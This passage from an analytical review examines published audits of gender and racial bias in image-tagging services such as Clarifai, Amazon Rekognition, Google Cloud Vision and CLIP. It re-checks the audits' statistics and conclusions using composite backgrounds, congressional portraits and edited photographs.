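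The same 307 women appear in every column. Clarifai identified 97% of them correctly in the wedding dress shop and about 6% in the garage, where it tagged well over a hundred of them as men. Both sets of tags date from December 2019, so an update can't explain the difference. The limit on the number of tags could explain why many women in the garage got no gendered word, but it can hardly explain why Clarifai tagged 72 men as women in the wedding dress shop.

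The wording of the tags may account for part of the effect. The researchers' list of tags for the wedding dress shop includes "bride". They counted "hostess" as a feminine word, so they may well have counted "bride" as one too. In that case, some of the 370 "women" could be people Clarifai tagged with a word that mainly described the shop. Tagging a man as a bride is still a mistake, but a different one from misjudging his gender from his face.

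The researchers also sent the services images of the empty rooms, and those tags would help here, but they print only Watson's tags for the wedding dress shop, which contain no word for a person. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of system. An empty kitchen and an empty construction site produced almost no gender signal inside a research model, while adding a man or a woman produced a clear one, centered on the figure. This doesn't tell us what happened inside Clarifai in 2019, and a room that suggests no gender when empty might still affect the result when a face is hard to classify.

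The sports bar doesn't fit the stereotype account. Workers rated it 7, the same as the professional kitchen, yet Clarifai tagged 250 people as women in the bar and 57 in the kitchen. Only the wedding dress shop had a higher count than the bar. Clarifai's F1 for women was as high in the bar as in the dress shop, and its F1 for men was much higher in the bar.

On average, Clarifai tagged 236 people as women in the four feminine rooms and 124 in the four masculine ones. Without the wedding dress shop and the garage, the averages are 191 and 160. Most of the evidence that stereotypes drive Clarifai's tags therefore comes from two photographs. Each setting has only one photograph, so the effect of its gender associations can't be separated from the effects of its lighting, its colors and everything else in the picture. The estimate for that one garage is very precise because it uses 597 sitters,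 but the study can't show how much results would vary between garages. Barlas and colleagues recommend several images per setting in future work, and note that many of theirs clearly come from well-off surroundings.

### Recognizing the room

A background can activate a stereotype only if the service recognizes what the background shows. The researchers therefore listed relevant tags for each room and counted the room as recognized if a description contained at least one of them. The table shows the percentage of composites whose room was recognized.

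| Background | Tags on the list | Amazon | Clarifai | Imagga | Microsoft | Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding dress shop | 30 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 43 | 99 |
| Baby nursery | 7 | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Home kitchen | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 12 | 81 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| University classroom | 23 | 92 | 100 | 88 | 0 | 82 |
| Professional kitchen | 18 | 19 | 100 | 6 | 20 | 86 |
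| Sports bar | 25 | 89 | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 |
| Mechanic's garage | 92 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 100 | 100 |

Requiring only one matching tag makes the test easy to meet, and easier for some rooms than others. The garage has 92 tags that count as a match, while the nursery has only seven. The researchers built the lists from tags the services had returned, so a short list may mean that the services returned few different tags describing that room.

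They then tested whether a service's recognition of the room was independent of the gender it assigned to the sitter, correctly or not. If so, the service should be equally likely to recognize the room for sitters it tagged as women, sitters it tagged as men and sitters whose gender it didn't guess. For the kindergarten classroom, for example, Microsoft recognized the room in 67% of the composites overall, but in 82% of those it tagged as women (41 of 50), 67% of those it tagged as men (309 of 459) and 58% of those with no gender guess (51 of 88).

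Bayes' theorem turns this around to give the probability of a gender tag once the room has been recognized:

P(woman | room) = P(room | woman) × P(woman) / P(room) = .82 × .084 / .672 ≈ .10

Microsoft tagged about 10% of the sitters as women when it recognized the classroom and 5% (9 of 196) when it didn't. The two judgments were connected, but the test can't show which influenced the other, or whether some quality of the composite affected both.

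The paper concludes that Clarifai recognized the rooms independently of gender. This is only trivially true, because Clarifai recognized seven of the rooms every time, so its recognition rate for them couldn't vary with gender. The conclusion also doesn't extend to Clarifai's gender tags, which changed greatly from one room to another.

The paper reports that Amazon's service often recognized the background better when it assigned the sitter a gender. The differences are mostly small, and some are based on very few people. In the professional kitchen, for example, Amazon recognized the room for two of the five sitters it tagged as women (40%).

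Watson usually either recognized the background or assigned a gender to the person, but not both. It recognized the home kitchen, the garage and the sports bar every time and never assigned a gender there. In the nursery, which it almost never recognized, it assigned a gender to 146 people. This fits the idea that tags compete for a limited number of places. The kindergarten classroom is a counterexample, because Watson never recognized it but assigned a gender to only four people there.

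The F1 scores for the composites count only images in which the service recognized the room. This makes almost no difference for Clarifai, but Amazon's score of .75 for men in the professional kitchen comes from about 116 of the 597 composites, while the plain-portrait score it is compared with comes from all the portraits.

### Amazon and the old baseline

Amazon's F1 for women fell from .84 on the plain portraits to between 0 and .59 across the eight rooms. It tagged 329 of the plain portraits as women, about 267 of them correctly, but only nine in the wedding dress shop and none in the garage or the kindergarten classroom. Its F1 for men rose from .37 to .82 in the garage and .88 in the university classroom. The paper takes this as a sign that masculine settings help Amazon recognize men.

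An update to Amazon's service is at least as good an explanation for much of this. Barlas, Krahn and colleagues sent the plain portraits to the services again in August 2021 for *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*. Even without added backgrounds, Amazon's F1 had risen to .86 for men and fallen to .60 for women. If some of that change came before December 2019, Amazon would have tagged more men and fewer women in the composites, whatever the background. Men's scores also rose in the nursery, from .37 to .68, which fits an update but not a stereotype.

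Clarifai had changed by 2021 too. Its F1 for women on plain portraits rose from .59 to .73, so that change may explain part of the rise to .88 in the wedding dress shop, though it can't explain the drop to .10 in the garage.

Comparing Amazon's results across rooms avoids the problem. Amazon tagged 208 people as men in the garage and 46 in the wedding dress shop, which fits the stereotype. But it tagged 148 as men in the nursery and only 43 in the sports bar. The room clearly affects Amazon's gender tags, but the effect doesn't consistently match how masculine people find the room.

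### Whose descriptions changed most

Gender tags are only part of a description, so Barlas and colleagues also measured how much the description changed overall. To test individual fairness, they calculated the cosine distance between the themes in the tags for each person's plain portrait and those in the tags for the same portrait in a room. They then averaged the distances for each combination of race and gender to see whether some groups' descriptions changed more than others'. They did this only for Clarifai and Amazon, the two services that were reasonably consistent in tagging both rooms and gender.

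With Clarifai, women's descriptions changed more than men's in the wedding dress shop, the home kitchen and the garage. The other five rooms showed no significant gender difference. Black people's descriptions changed more than those of at least one other group in six rooms, and more than those of all three other groups in four of the six. The largest average distance was 0.291, for Black women in the garage, where Asian men had the smallest, at 0.197.

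Amazon's descriptions of women changed more than its descriptions of men in all eight rooms. This difference comes more from the plain portraits than from the rooms. From the published averages, demographic tags made up about 12% of Amazon's tags for women on the plain portraits, but only about 4% for men, because Amazon rarely tagged anyone as a man in 2018. In the wedding dress shop and the garage, these tags almost disappeared for everyone, so women's descriptions lost a larger share of their tags.

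The racial pattern at Amazon was also weaker than the paper suggests. Descriptions of Asian people changed significantly more than those of all three other groups only in the sports bar, although the paper states that they changed more than those of other races in every room but the kindergarten classroom. In the remaining six rooms, they changed significantly more than those of one or two groups, and in the professional kitchen, descriptions of white people also changed more than those of Black people.

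The paper also concludes that white men's descriptions were much more consistent across backgrounds than those of other groups, but its own averages don't support this. White men had the smallest change in none of the 16 comparisons (two services across eight rooms), while Latino men had the smallest in seven. In Amazon's wedding dress shop results, white men's descriptions changed slightly more than those of any other group of men.

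### Abstract and concrete tags

The study's last measure comes from social psychology. *When do we Communicate Stereotypes?* (Wigboldus, Spears and Semin) defines linguistic expectancy bias as the tendency to describe expected information more abstractly than unexpected information. For example, an observer who expects doctors to be men might describe a man in white clothes in a hospital as a "doctor", while one who finds the scene surprising might write only "man in white".

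Psychologists usually measure the bias in sentences about behavior on a four-step scale. A verb for a visible act ("hits") scores 1, a verb that interprets the act ("hurts") scores 2, a verb for a state of mind ("hates") scores 3, and an adjective ("aggressive") scores 4. Higher-scoring words give less information about the event and more about the person. Readers of these more abstract descriptions are more likely to attribute the behavior to character, which helps sustain the stereotype.

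The evidence in people is mixed. Garrido, Saraiva and Semin (2022), in *Does the Linguistic Expectancy Bias Extend to a Second Language?*, asked 29 Portuguese speakers to describe things a male or female friend had done. Descriptions of men's behavior averaged 2.60 on the scale when the behavior was stereotypically male and 1.85 when it was stereotypically female. For women, the difference was small and not significant (2.24 for female behavior and 2.07 for male).

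Barlas and colleagues adapted the idea to tags by comparing the shares of tags under their abstract and concrete themes. They use human behavior as a benchmark because people will read the tags, and they don't claim that a tagging service thinks like a person. If Clarifai's output followed the human pattern, women would get relatively more abstract tags in the wedding dress shop and relatively more concrete ones in the garage. Amazon's output had no abstract tags, so it can't really be tested this way.

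The next table shows how the average share of each kind of tag in Clarifai's descriptions changed from the plain portraits, in percentage points.

| Room and type of tag | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding dress shop: abstract | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| Wedding dress shop: concrete | +13.6 | +16.6 |
| Garage: abstract | −14.2 | −13.0 |
| Garage: concrete | +5.0 | +3.0 |

All four differences go in the predicted direction, and the paper describes Clarifai as generally consistent with the theory. But the differences are small, and neither of those in abstract tags is significant. The paper marks both differences in concrete tags as significant at the .002 level, a threshold chosen because there were so many tests. For the wedding dress shop that looks like a mistake, since the reported t statistic of 2.62 corresponds to a p-value of about .009, so only one of the four differences is clearly significant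 at that level.

Clarifai's figures also appear inconsistent. The paper gives both the change in each share and the final share, so subtracting the change from the final share should give the share on the plain portraits. For concrete tags on women, this gives 21% from the wedding dress shop figures and 27% from the garage figures, although the plain portraits are the same. Amazon's figures are consistent. Either at least one of Clarifai's figures is wrong, or the two comparisons used different baselines.

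The best evidence for the theory comes from comparing the two backgrounds directly, without the baseline. In the wedding dress shop, 21.6% of Clarifai's tags for women were abstract, compared with 18.0% for men. In the garage, the shares were almost equal, at 5.2% for women and 5.5% for men. So women's descriptions were more abstract only in the setting where people expect to see women. But the tag "bride" could also explain this difference. The researchers count social roles as abstract, so that one tag could make a description both more feminine and more abstract. Clarifai also used far fewer abstract tags for both women and men in the garage, which left little room for a difference.

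Black men were an exception in the wedding dress shop, where Clarifai described them less abstractly than in the plain portraits. The paper takes this as a sign that Clarifai treated them as less congruent with the setting. That may be right, but the paper offers no separate evidence of a stereotype about Black men and weddings. The theory can also explain almost any racial difference if the expectation is chosen after the results are known.

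### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and fairness?

From these results, Barlas and colleagues argue that a tagging service can either reproduce human stereotypes and get people's gender right more often, or avoid them and make more mistakes. Their main evidence is that Clarifai, whose output most resembled human stereotyping, was also the best at recognizing gender.

Comparing five services can't establish much, because they also differ in vocabulary, number of tags and presumably training data. Clarifai had the best pair of F1 scores on the plain portraits too, which had no setting that could prompt stereotyping.

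Clarifai's results in the different rooms test the claim better, and mostly go against it. The percentages below come from the published counts and F1 scores, and show the share of sitters Clarifai tagged with the correct gender.

| Background | Workers' rating | Correct gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sports bar | 7 | 87 |
| Baby nursery | 4 | 83 |
| Home kitchen | 4 | 79 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 76 |
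| University classroom | 5 | 75 |
| None (plain portrait) | – | 70 |
| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 69 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 58 |
| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 51 |

The two most strongly gendered rooms are near the bottom. The wedding dress shop made Clarifai better at recognizing women but worse at recognizing men by about the same amount, so its overall accuracy didn't improve. The garage made it much worse at recognizing women and no better at recognizing men. If Clarifai was using stereotypes in these rooms, they didn't make it more accurate overall.

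The same people appear in every room, so the room contains no information about anyone's gender. A service that relies on the room to infer gender can only lose accuracy, except where the room happens to offset a bias the service already had.

Outside the experiment, a setting is often informative about a person's gender. Suppose that 90% of the people photographed in wedding dress shops are women. If Clarifai tagged them as it tagged the composites, it would tag 97% of the women and 40% of the men correctly, or 91% of everyone. If it disregarded the shop and tagged them as it tagged the plain portraits, it would tag 42% of the women and all of the men correctly, or 48% of everyone. In this case, the stereotype makes the service far more accurate on average but less accurate for men. The paper compares this to airport body scanners, which require a security officer to select a male or female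 setting. The scanners work quickly for most passengers but badly for those whose bodies don't match the ones the setting was designed for.

How bad the trade-off is depends on how the errors affect people, which F1 can't measure. A woman tagged "man" in a garage and a man tagged "woman" in a dress shop count equally as mistakes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, surveyed people about errors in image search and found that only some errors reflect stereotypes and that some are more harmful than others. A company could also stop using gender tags, as Google did, which removes this kind of error along with any use the tags had.

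## Official portraits of members of Congress

*Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) used official portraits of members of the US Congress and pictures the same politicians posted on Twitter as more realistic test images. Most of the analysis concerns Google Cloud Vision.

Co-author Jeff Lockhart recalls in *AI gender bias and computational social science* (2020) that the team set out to study how politicians use images on Twitter, not to do an audit, and that sorting so many images by hand would have taken an enormous amount of work. In a comparison the paper cites, Google's service coded 1,818 images in under five minutes, while a person took almost 35 hours. But researchers use these services because they don't already know what is in their pictures, so they can't check the labels.

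### Two sets of photographs of the same people

Official portraits are useful for this test because the members' gender, age, race, party and job are public knowledge. The researchers took the portraits from Wikipedia. The Government Printing Office produces them for the official congressional directory, and nearly all show one person in business clothes in front of a plain background, sometimes with a flag. Since everyone pictured has the same job, differences in the occupations Google assigns can't reflect differences in their actual jobs.

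The second set consists of 198,170 images that the members tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018. These vary in content and style as much as other social media pictures. If Google's labels are biased on the portraits, they are probably biased on the tweeted images too, where bias is much harder to distinguish from real differences in what men and women post.

To check Google's labels, the team paid online workers to look at 9,250 of the tweeted images. Each image came with five possible labels, some from Google and the rest picked at random from labels for other images. Workers ticked the ones that applied and noted whether they saw men, women or children. They mostly rejected the random labels and accepted Google's, especially those with higher confidence scores. The check covered only labels with a confidence of at least 0.75.

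The labels Google returned had high precision, but checking them did not reveal which true labels were missing. The workers who checked them could confirm that a congresswoman has brown hair without learning that Google had left "brown hair" off a picture of a brown-haired congressman. Google returned only about five of the many labels that would have been true of each image, so its labels could nearly all be correct and still give different kinds of facts about men and women.

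Schwemmer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. A service shows bias in identification if it recognizes people of one gender less reliably than people of another, and bias in content if it returns different labels for people of different genders when their pictures show the same things.

### Bias in identification

For this test the researchers used Google's object detection function, which at the time distinguished men from women (Google has since removed the distinction). It recognized 75.5% of the women in the official portraits and 85.8% of the men.

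About 110 members of that Congress were women, so the gap is roughly 11 people. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few women, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 19 percentage points. Google labeled only about two of the women's portraits as men, a false-positive rate of 1.8%, so it labeled most of the women it missed as neither women nor men. A portrait marked only "person" would presumably also count as a miss, so the result doesn't show that Google failed to detect a person.

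In the tweeted images, Google recognized 45.3% of the men that the workers saw and only 25.8% of the women. False positives were again rare, at about 1% for women and 2.3% for men. The gap in recognition is nearly twice as large as in the portraits, which suggests that the problem is no smaller in ordinary use, but it is harder to interpret. Women may have stood in the background or in large groups more often than men, which would make them harder to detect. The researchers also oversampled images with rare labels and images from members of underrepresented groups, so these rates may not hold for all 198,170 images.

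Some newer models also favor men, though in a different kind of test. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* reports a test of four research models on pictures of people whose gender was unclear. When asked what the person was doing, most of the models avoided mentioning gender. When they had to guess the person's gender, all four called hairdressers male in 88–97% of the images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Because the pictures have no correct answer for gender, the test measures the models' default guess rather than their ability to recognize women.

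### Bias in content

To define bias in content, Schwemmer and colleagues use conditional demographic parity, the group comparison restricted to images with the same relevant content. For a given label, it requires that

P(label | content, woman) = P(label | content, man)

The idea comes from research on algorithmic decisions. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) call it conditional statistical parity and apply it to defendants awaiting trial. It would require, for example, that courts detain Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at the same rate.

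Schwemmer and colleagues illustrate the definition with suits. If men and women in a sample wear suits equally often, an unbiased service should return "suit" equally often for both. If they don't, comparing the raw rates is misleading. For example, 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women might wear suits. A service that labels 60 of the men in suits and 30 of the women in suits is unbiased under this definition because it labels 75% of each group, even though men get the label twice as often. If it labels only 10 of the women in suits, their rate falls to 25% and the service is biased, even though every label it returned is correct.

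A service could learn this bias from its training pictures. If all the men in them wore suits and none of the women did, the service might learn that the label "suit" is almost never right for a picture that shows a woman or something associated with women, such as long hair. It would then tend to omit the label when a woman is wearing a suit. The associations in real training data are weaker, but they could have the same effect.

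### Which labels go with which gender

The researchers first used chi-squared tests to find the labels most strongly associated with each gender. The test compares how many women and men got a label with how many would have gotten it if gender made no difference. Google applied "smile" to more than 90% of the women and less than 25% of the men. That is roughly 99 of 110 women and 107 of 430 men. If gender made no difference, about 42 of those 206 labels would have gone to women.

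The statistic squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers, divides by the expected number, and adds the results for women and men with and without the label. The team applied Yates's correction, which shrinks each gap by half a portrait so that small counts don't look too significant. For "smile", the result is about 155. A result above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level, the threshold the team used.

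A large χ² doesn't show that a label is biased, because the test doesn't account for what the pictures contain. No congresswoman wore a necktie and no congressman had long hair, so the labels for neckties and long hair should differ by gender. The researchers had to check separately what the pictures contained.

Google gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men, and "black hair" and "brown hair" showed similar patterns. The researchers found that hats hid the hair of 2% of the women, while 3% of the men were completely bald and another 7% had hair only at the sides. Even if the partly bald men count as having no hair, 98% of the women and 90% of the men had visible hair, a gap far too small to explain the difference in labels. Google also never returned "bald" or "short hair", so its labels rarely described the hair that was typical of the men.

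The result depends on what counts as the same content. Someone could argue that "hairstyle" suits long or carefully arranged hair better than a short back and sides. The portraits can't test this because they include no long-haired congressmen. The argument is weaker for "brown hair", which is equally true of short hair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out a related weakness in the definition: the factors that seem legitimate to control for are often correlated with group membership, and controlling for them doesn't necessarily reduce disparities.

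The label "smile" was even harder to check. One author tried to count the smiles in the portraits but kept finding borderline cases, such as smirks and people who showed their teeth but didn't look happy. By this count, 91% of the women and 86% of the men were smiling, a much smaller difference than in Google's labels. Schwemmer and colleagues still left "smile" out of their evidence and advise others to avoid labels this ambiguous, because attempts to define a smile give results that vary with age, race and even dental health.

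They may have been too cautious in this case. Google's labels could meet the parity requirement only if about a quarter of the men were smiling, and borderline cases are unlikely to explain a difference of about 60 percentage points. But women may have smiled more broadly, which would make their smiles easier to detect, and a yes-or-no count can't rule that out.

### Looks and occupations

Google also labeled men "businessperson", "spokesperson", "white collar worker" and "military officer" more often than women. The only occupation label it gave more often to women was "television presenter". Schwemmer and colleagues connect this with the "weather girls" whom American television stations hired in the 1950s to attract viewers. That history may have shaped the training data, but an audit can't show whether it did. Makeup and a brightly colored jacket in front of a studio background might be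 enough to prompt the label.

Google also labeled some of the women "girl", while it labeled men "gentleman". The youngest man and the youngest woman in the set were both 34.

According to the paper, none of these labels is necessarily wrong, since many members of Congress have been in business and many have brown hair. This is fair for hair color but too generous for "girl", and for "television presenter" unless the woman had once been one. The workers who approved of Google's labels were also looking at tweeted images, not the portraits. Hair labels are therefore the best example of labels that are correct but biased, because anyone can see that the men have hair too, even though their labels don't mention it.

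To measure the overall pattern, three of the authors sorted Google's labels into categories and counted how many of each kind every portrait received. They then used negative binomial regression to compare the counts for men and women while holding age, party and race constant. This method for predicting counts allows the variance to exceed the average, whereas the simplest count models assume the two are equal.

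| Labels per portrait | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traits and body | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Portraits of women got about three times as many labels for physical traits as portraits of men. Portraits of men got about one and a half times as many labels for occupation, and also more labels for clothing.

The regression adjusts for who the sitters are but not for what the portraits show. Some of the gap in physical-trait labels must come from tags such as "long hair", which were true only of women, and some of the gap in clothing labels could come from neckties. The occupation gap is better evidence of bias because everyone had the same job. As with Clarifai, a limit on labels per picture could also link the two results.

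The same analysis found no substantial effect of ethnicity, but this is limited evidence because the models divided members only into white and nonwhite. Opposite effects for Black and Asian members could cancel out, as could differences within a category, such as more prestigious occupations for one group than another. The 2018 audit of the Chicago portraits found the largest racial differences in Clarifai and Watson, which this study didn't test.

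### Amazon and Microsoft

The team repeated the portrait test with Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Computer Vision. The table shows some labels each service tended to give to one gender.

| Service | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Google | girl, beauty, hairstyle, television presenter | gentleman, businessperson, white collar worker |
| Amazon | girl, teen, kid, home decor | attorney, executive |
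| Microsoft | girl, cake, kitchen | – |

All three services also gave "smile" to women much more often than to men. An ordinary accuracy check would catch Microsoft's "cake" and "kitchen" labels, unlike Google's errors, because none of the portraits contained a cake or a kitchen. Lockhart also lists "plate", "umbrella" and "laptop", and argues that the kitchen labels reproduce a sexist trope. That doesn't explain "umbrella" or "laptop", and Microsoft had also tagged one of the Chicago portraits "donut", so some of these labels may only show that the service made a lot of mistakes.

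Amazon's labels are more surprising, because it had given the Chicago portraits no occupation tags. An update to the service could explain the change, but so could the clothes, since a suit suggests "attorney" more than a grey T-shirt does. If the clothes are the reason, the Chicago portraits understated Amazon's stereotyping because they lacked the cues that prompt it.

### Why the researchers kept the clothes and hair

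Clothing, jewelry and hair are confounds in these portraits, but the researchers deliberately kept them. Lockhart argues that in laboratory photographs with these cropped out, a service can judge gender only from features such as nose shape, whereas people in everyday pictures show their gender largely through how they dress and wear their hair.

Such cues would be hard to remove completely. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* examines two large collections of photographs and finds cues correlated with gender everywhere, from people's poses and positions to the average color of the image. Methods meant to remove gender from the pictures took out more of the scene than of the person.

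Because the study kept the cues, it can't show what Google responded to. Google might have labeled a man with long hair and earrings "television presenter" too. For the congresswomen, the effect would be much the same either way. Katzman and colleagues describe this as one form of stereotyping, in which a tagging service links a feature that is common among women, such as long hair, with something unrelated, such as being a nurse. But someone trying to fix the service would need to know which feature was responsible.

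### How biased labels can produce false findings

Google applied the label "girl" to about 5% of the images tweeted by congresswomen and 1.5% of those tweeted by congressmen. Images from men more often got labels for officials, vehicles, technology and the military. The portraits show that Google calls some adult women "girl", so the women may have been posting pictures of themselves. A researcher who trusted the labels could easily conclude instead that congresswomen post about girls and fashion while congressmen post about business and defense.

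The error can also distort comparisons that aren't about gender. According to the labels, Democrats tweeted more pictures of girls and children than Republicans did, but more of the Democrats were women. Suppose every member posts the same number of pictures of themselves, and a service labels 10% of the women's pictures "girl" and none of the men's. If a third of the Democrats and a tenth of the Republicans are women, "girl" will appear on 3.3% of the Democrats' pictures and 1% of the Republicans', even though the parties behave identically. Lockhart says only that the reported difference might be an artifact of this kind. Checking the workers' notes on who appeared in each image would be one way to find out.

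Schwemmer and colleagues go further and conclude that very few of the gender differences in the tweets are reliable. The portraits don't fully support this, because they can reveal bias only in labels for things they contain. They contain no vehicles, for example, so men in Congress may really have tweeted more pictures of vehicles.

In *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images*, Xi, Ma and colleagues (2019) used Google's labels to compare Facebook photographs posted by Democrats and Republicans. They included only white male politicians so that gender and race wouldn't distort the results. Schwemmer and colleagues consider this restriction a last resort because it rules out many of the questions worth asking. It also controls only for the account holder's gender and race. The other people in the Democrats' photographs were less often white (71%, against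 83% for Republicans), so racial bias in the labels could still have affected the comparison.

Another option is to correct for the errors by having people code a sample by hand, estimating how the errors vary, and adjusting the results. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives the example of a tool that rates the toxicity of online comments. The tool was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments in which people mentioned their race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic by its ratings, but human ratings showed no detectable relationship. Errors that depend on other variables can create false effects as well as hide real ones, though many researchers assume that errors can only hide them. Only one of the 48 text studies reviewed in the paper had made any correction for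 classification errors.

This makes them more optimistic than Schwemmer and colleagues, who call the services unsuitable for research on gender. Even biased labels can be useful with a good hand-coded sample. But a label as rare as "girl" would need a large sample, and human coders might disagree on the right answer for "smile".

Researchers still face the problem with newer tools. Qi and Ling (2026), in *Perceive, Refine, Reason*, searched 103,920 Facebook images from members of Congress for flags, podiums and suits, using an off-the-shelf object detector and a vision-language model to check its results. On a hand-labeled test set, 93.5% of the suits the system reported were correct, but it found only 40.6% of those present. Qi and Ling still compare the parties, assuming that the system misses suits equally often for both because it has no information about party. But the images show who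 is wearing the suit, and if the system misses more of women's suits, it will undercount Democrats' suits, as in the example from 2020. The odds that an image contained a suit were 0.93 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, and a difference of two or three percentage points in the detection rate could create or hide a gap that small. Qi and Ling acknowledge that they didn't measure errors by demographic group, and recommend doing so where fairness is at stake.

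*Adapting Public Personas* (Qi, Dave and Ling, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, used a different model to label almost the same collection of images and concluded that Republicans used more formal visuals. The 2026 results suggest that Democrats appeared more often in formal indoor speaking settings. The two studies measured formality differently, so both could be right, but the difference in results could also come from the models.

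## Editing one photograph: the thermometer test and faces changed by degrees

The congressional portraits differ in hair, clothing and jewelry as well as gender, so they can't show which of these a service responds to. Editing one photograph helps narrow this down because most of the picture stays the same. In April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, published one such test, which went viral.

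### A thermometer labeled "gun"

Early in the pandemic, many countries checked travelers' temperatures with handheld thermometers. AlgorithmWatch first sent Google Cloud Vision two photographs of people holding one. Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* (2020) reports that Google's labels included "gun" for the dark-skinned person and "electronic device" for the light-skinned person. The second test used a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. Google again returned "gun", but with a salmon-colored overlay on the hand, it returned "monocular". A later AlgorithmWatch article, *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, gives the lighter hand's label as "tool". Google returns several labels per picture, so both accounts could be right.

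These results date from April 3. By April 6, Google had updated the service and the label "gun" no longer appeared. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result "unacceptable" and apologized for any harm. She said that Google had found objects mislabeled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", with "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". The company had adjusted its confidence scores so that the service returned "gun" only when its confidence was very high.

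Frey gave no error rates, so her statement leaves open whether thermometers are mistaken for guns more often in dark hands, even if the mistake occurs with hands of every color. Kayser-Bril suggests that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, which is plausible but impossible to check from outside. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral student who studied bias in automated systems, tried several more images and thought this might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias."

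### What a single pair can show

The edited photograph proves that the overlay changed Google's label for that picture on that day, but not that skin color was the reason. An overlay can also flatten the shadows on a hand and change its contrast with the object it holds. A blue overlay would have been a useful control, as would a dark overlay on a light hand.

Google's labels were also known to change for reasons unrelated to people. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added random specks to pictures and got completely different labels, although a person could still recognize the pictures. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports a similar effect from rotating the picture.

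An edit unrelated to race can cause an error that looks racist. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 model correctly described an upright portrait of an elderly man, but labeled him a proboscis monkey when the portrait was on its side and a gorilla when it was upside down.

A proper test would repeat the edit on many hands and record which version gets the label "gun" when the labels differ. Suppose only one version gets that label in 10 of 100 pairs, and it is the darker version in nine of those. If skin tone made no difference, each of the 10 would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or about 2%. A single pair with different labels always splits one to nothing, so it can't be evidence of a pattern.

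One pair of images can still justify running the larger test. Deborah Raji, a computer vision specialist at the AI Now Institute, told Kayser-Bril that American schools, concert halls and supermarkets use weapon recognition tools that "could easily have the same biases".

### "Gorillas" and the blocked label

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the new Google Photos app had labeled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, "gorillas". According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Google said it was "appalled" and promised longer-term fixes, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". In the meantime, Google stopped using the label.

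Eight years later the label was still missing. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that *The New York Times* loaded 44 images into the app. Searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, although some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, though a search for "gorilla" did return a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape with the word visible on it. Google said the benefit of labeling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

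That is a reasonable position for a company with so many users. If an app processed a billion photographs of people and made this mistake once in ten million, it would still insult 100 people. But blocking a label doesn't repair the model. A tagging model gives every label a score, and the block removes one label afterward. Whatever made the model confuse a person with an ape remains and can affect other labels that nobody thought to block.

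Kayser-Bril's 2021 AlgorithmWatch article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, reports that Google Cloud Vision labeled a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters "Mammals" but did not give that label to a version with lighter skin. With other cartoon characters, adding a dark overlay usually produced an animal label. The test again used a few pictures with overlays, and Cloud Vision may not use the same model as Google Photos. Apple's app labeled the darker characters "Animals", but it had also given that label to the children of a white AlgorithmWatch employee.

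A more recent case shows that blocking words does little to change what the software can recognize. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana", but searching for "hemp" brought up the expected pictures.

Raising a confidence threshold has the same weakness. Suppose a model scores a thermometer 0.75 for "gun" in a dark hand and 0.65 in a light one. With a threshold of 0.70, only the image with the dark hand gets the label. With a threshold of 0.90, neither image does, but the gap of 0.10 remains, and an object that looks a little more like a gun could again get the label only in the dark hand.

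Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, show this with OpenAI's CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches a picture. They gave it the congressional portraits and a list of 300 occupations. When they kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

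The choice of labels also affects the results. In another test, the team had CLIP sort 10,000 photographs of faces using a list that included four labels for animals and three for criminals. It put 14.4% of the Black people in an animal category, compared with at most 7.6% of any other group. It also gave 29.5% of those aged 10 to 19 an animal or criminal label, but this fell to 14.7% when the researchers added "child" to the list without changing the model.

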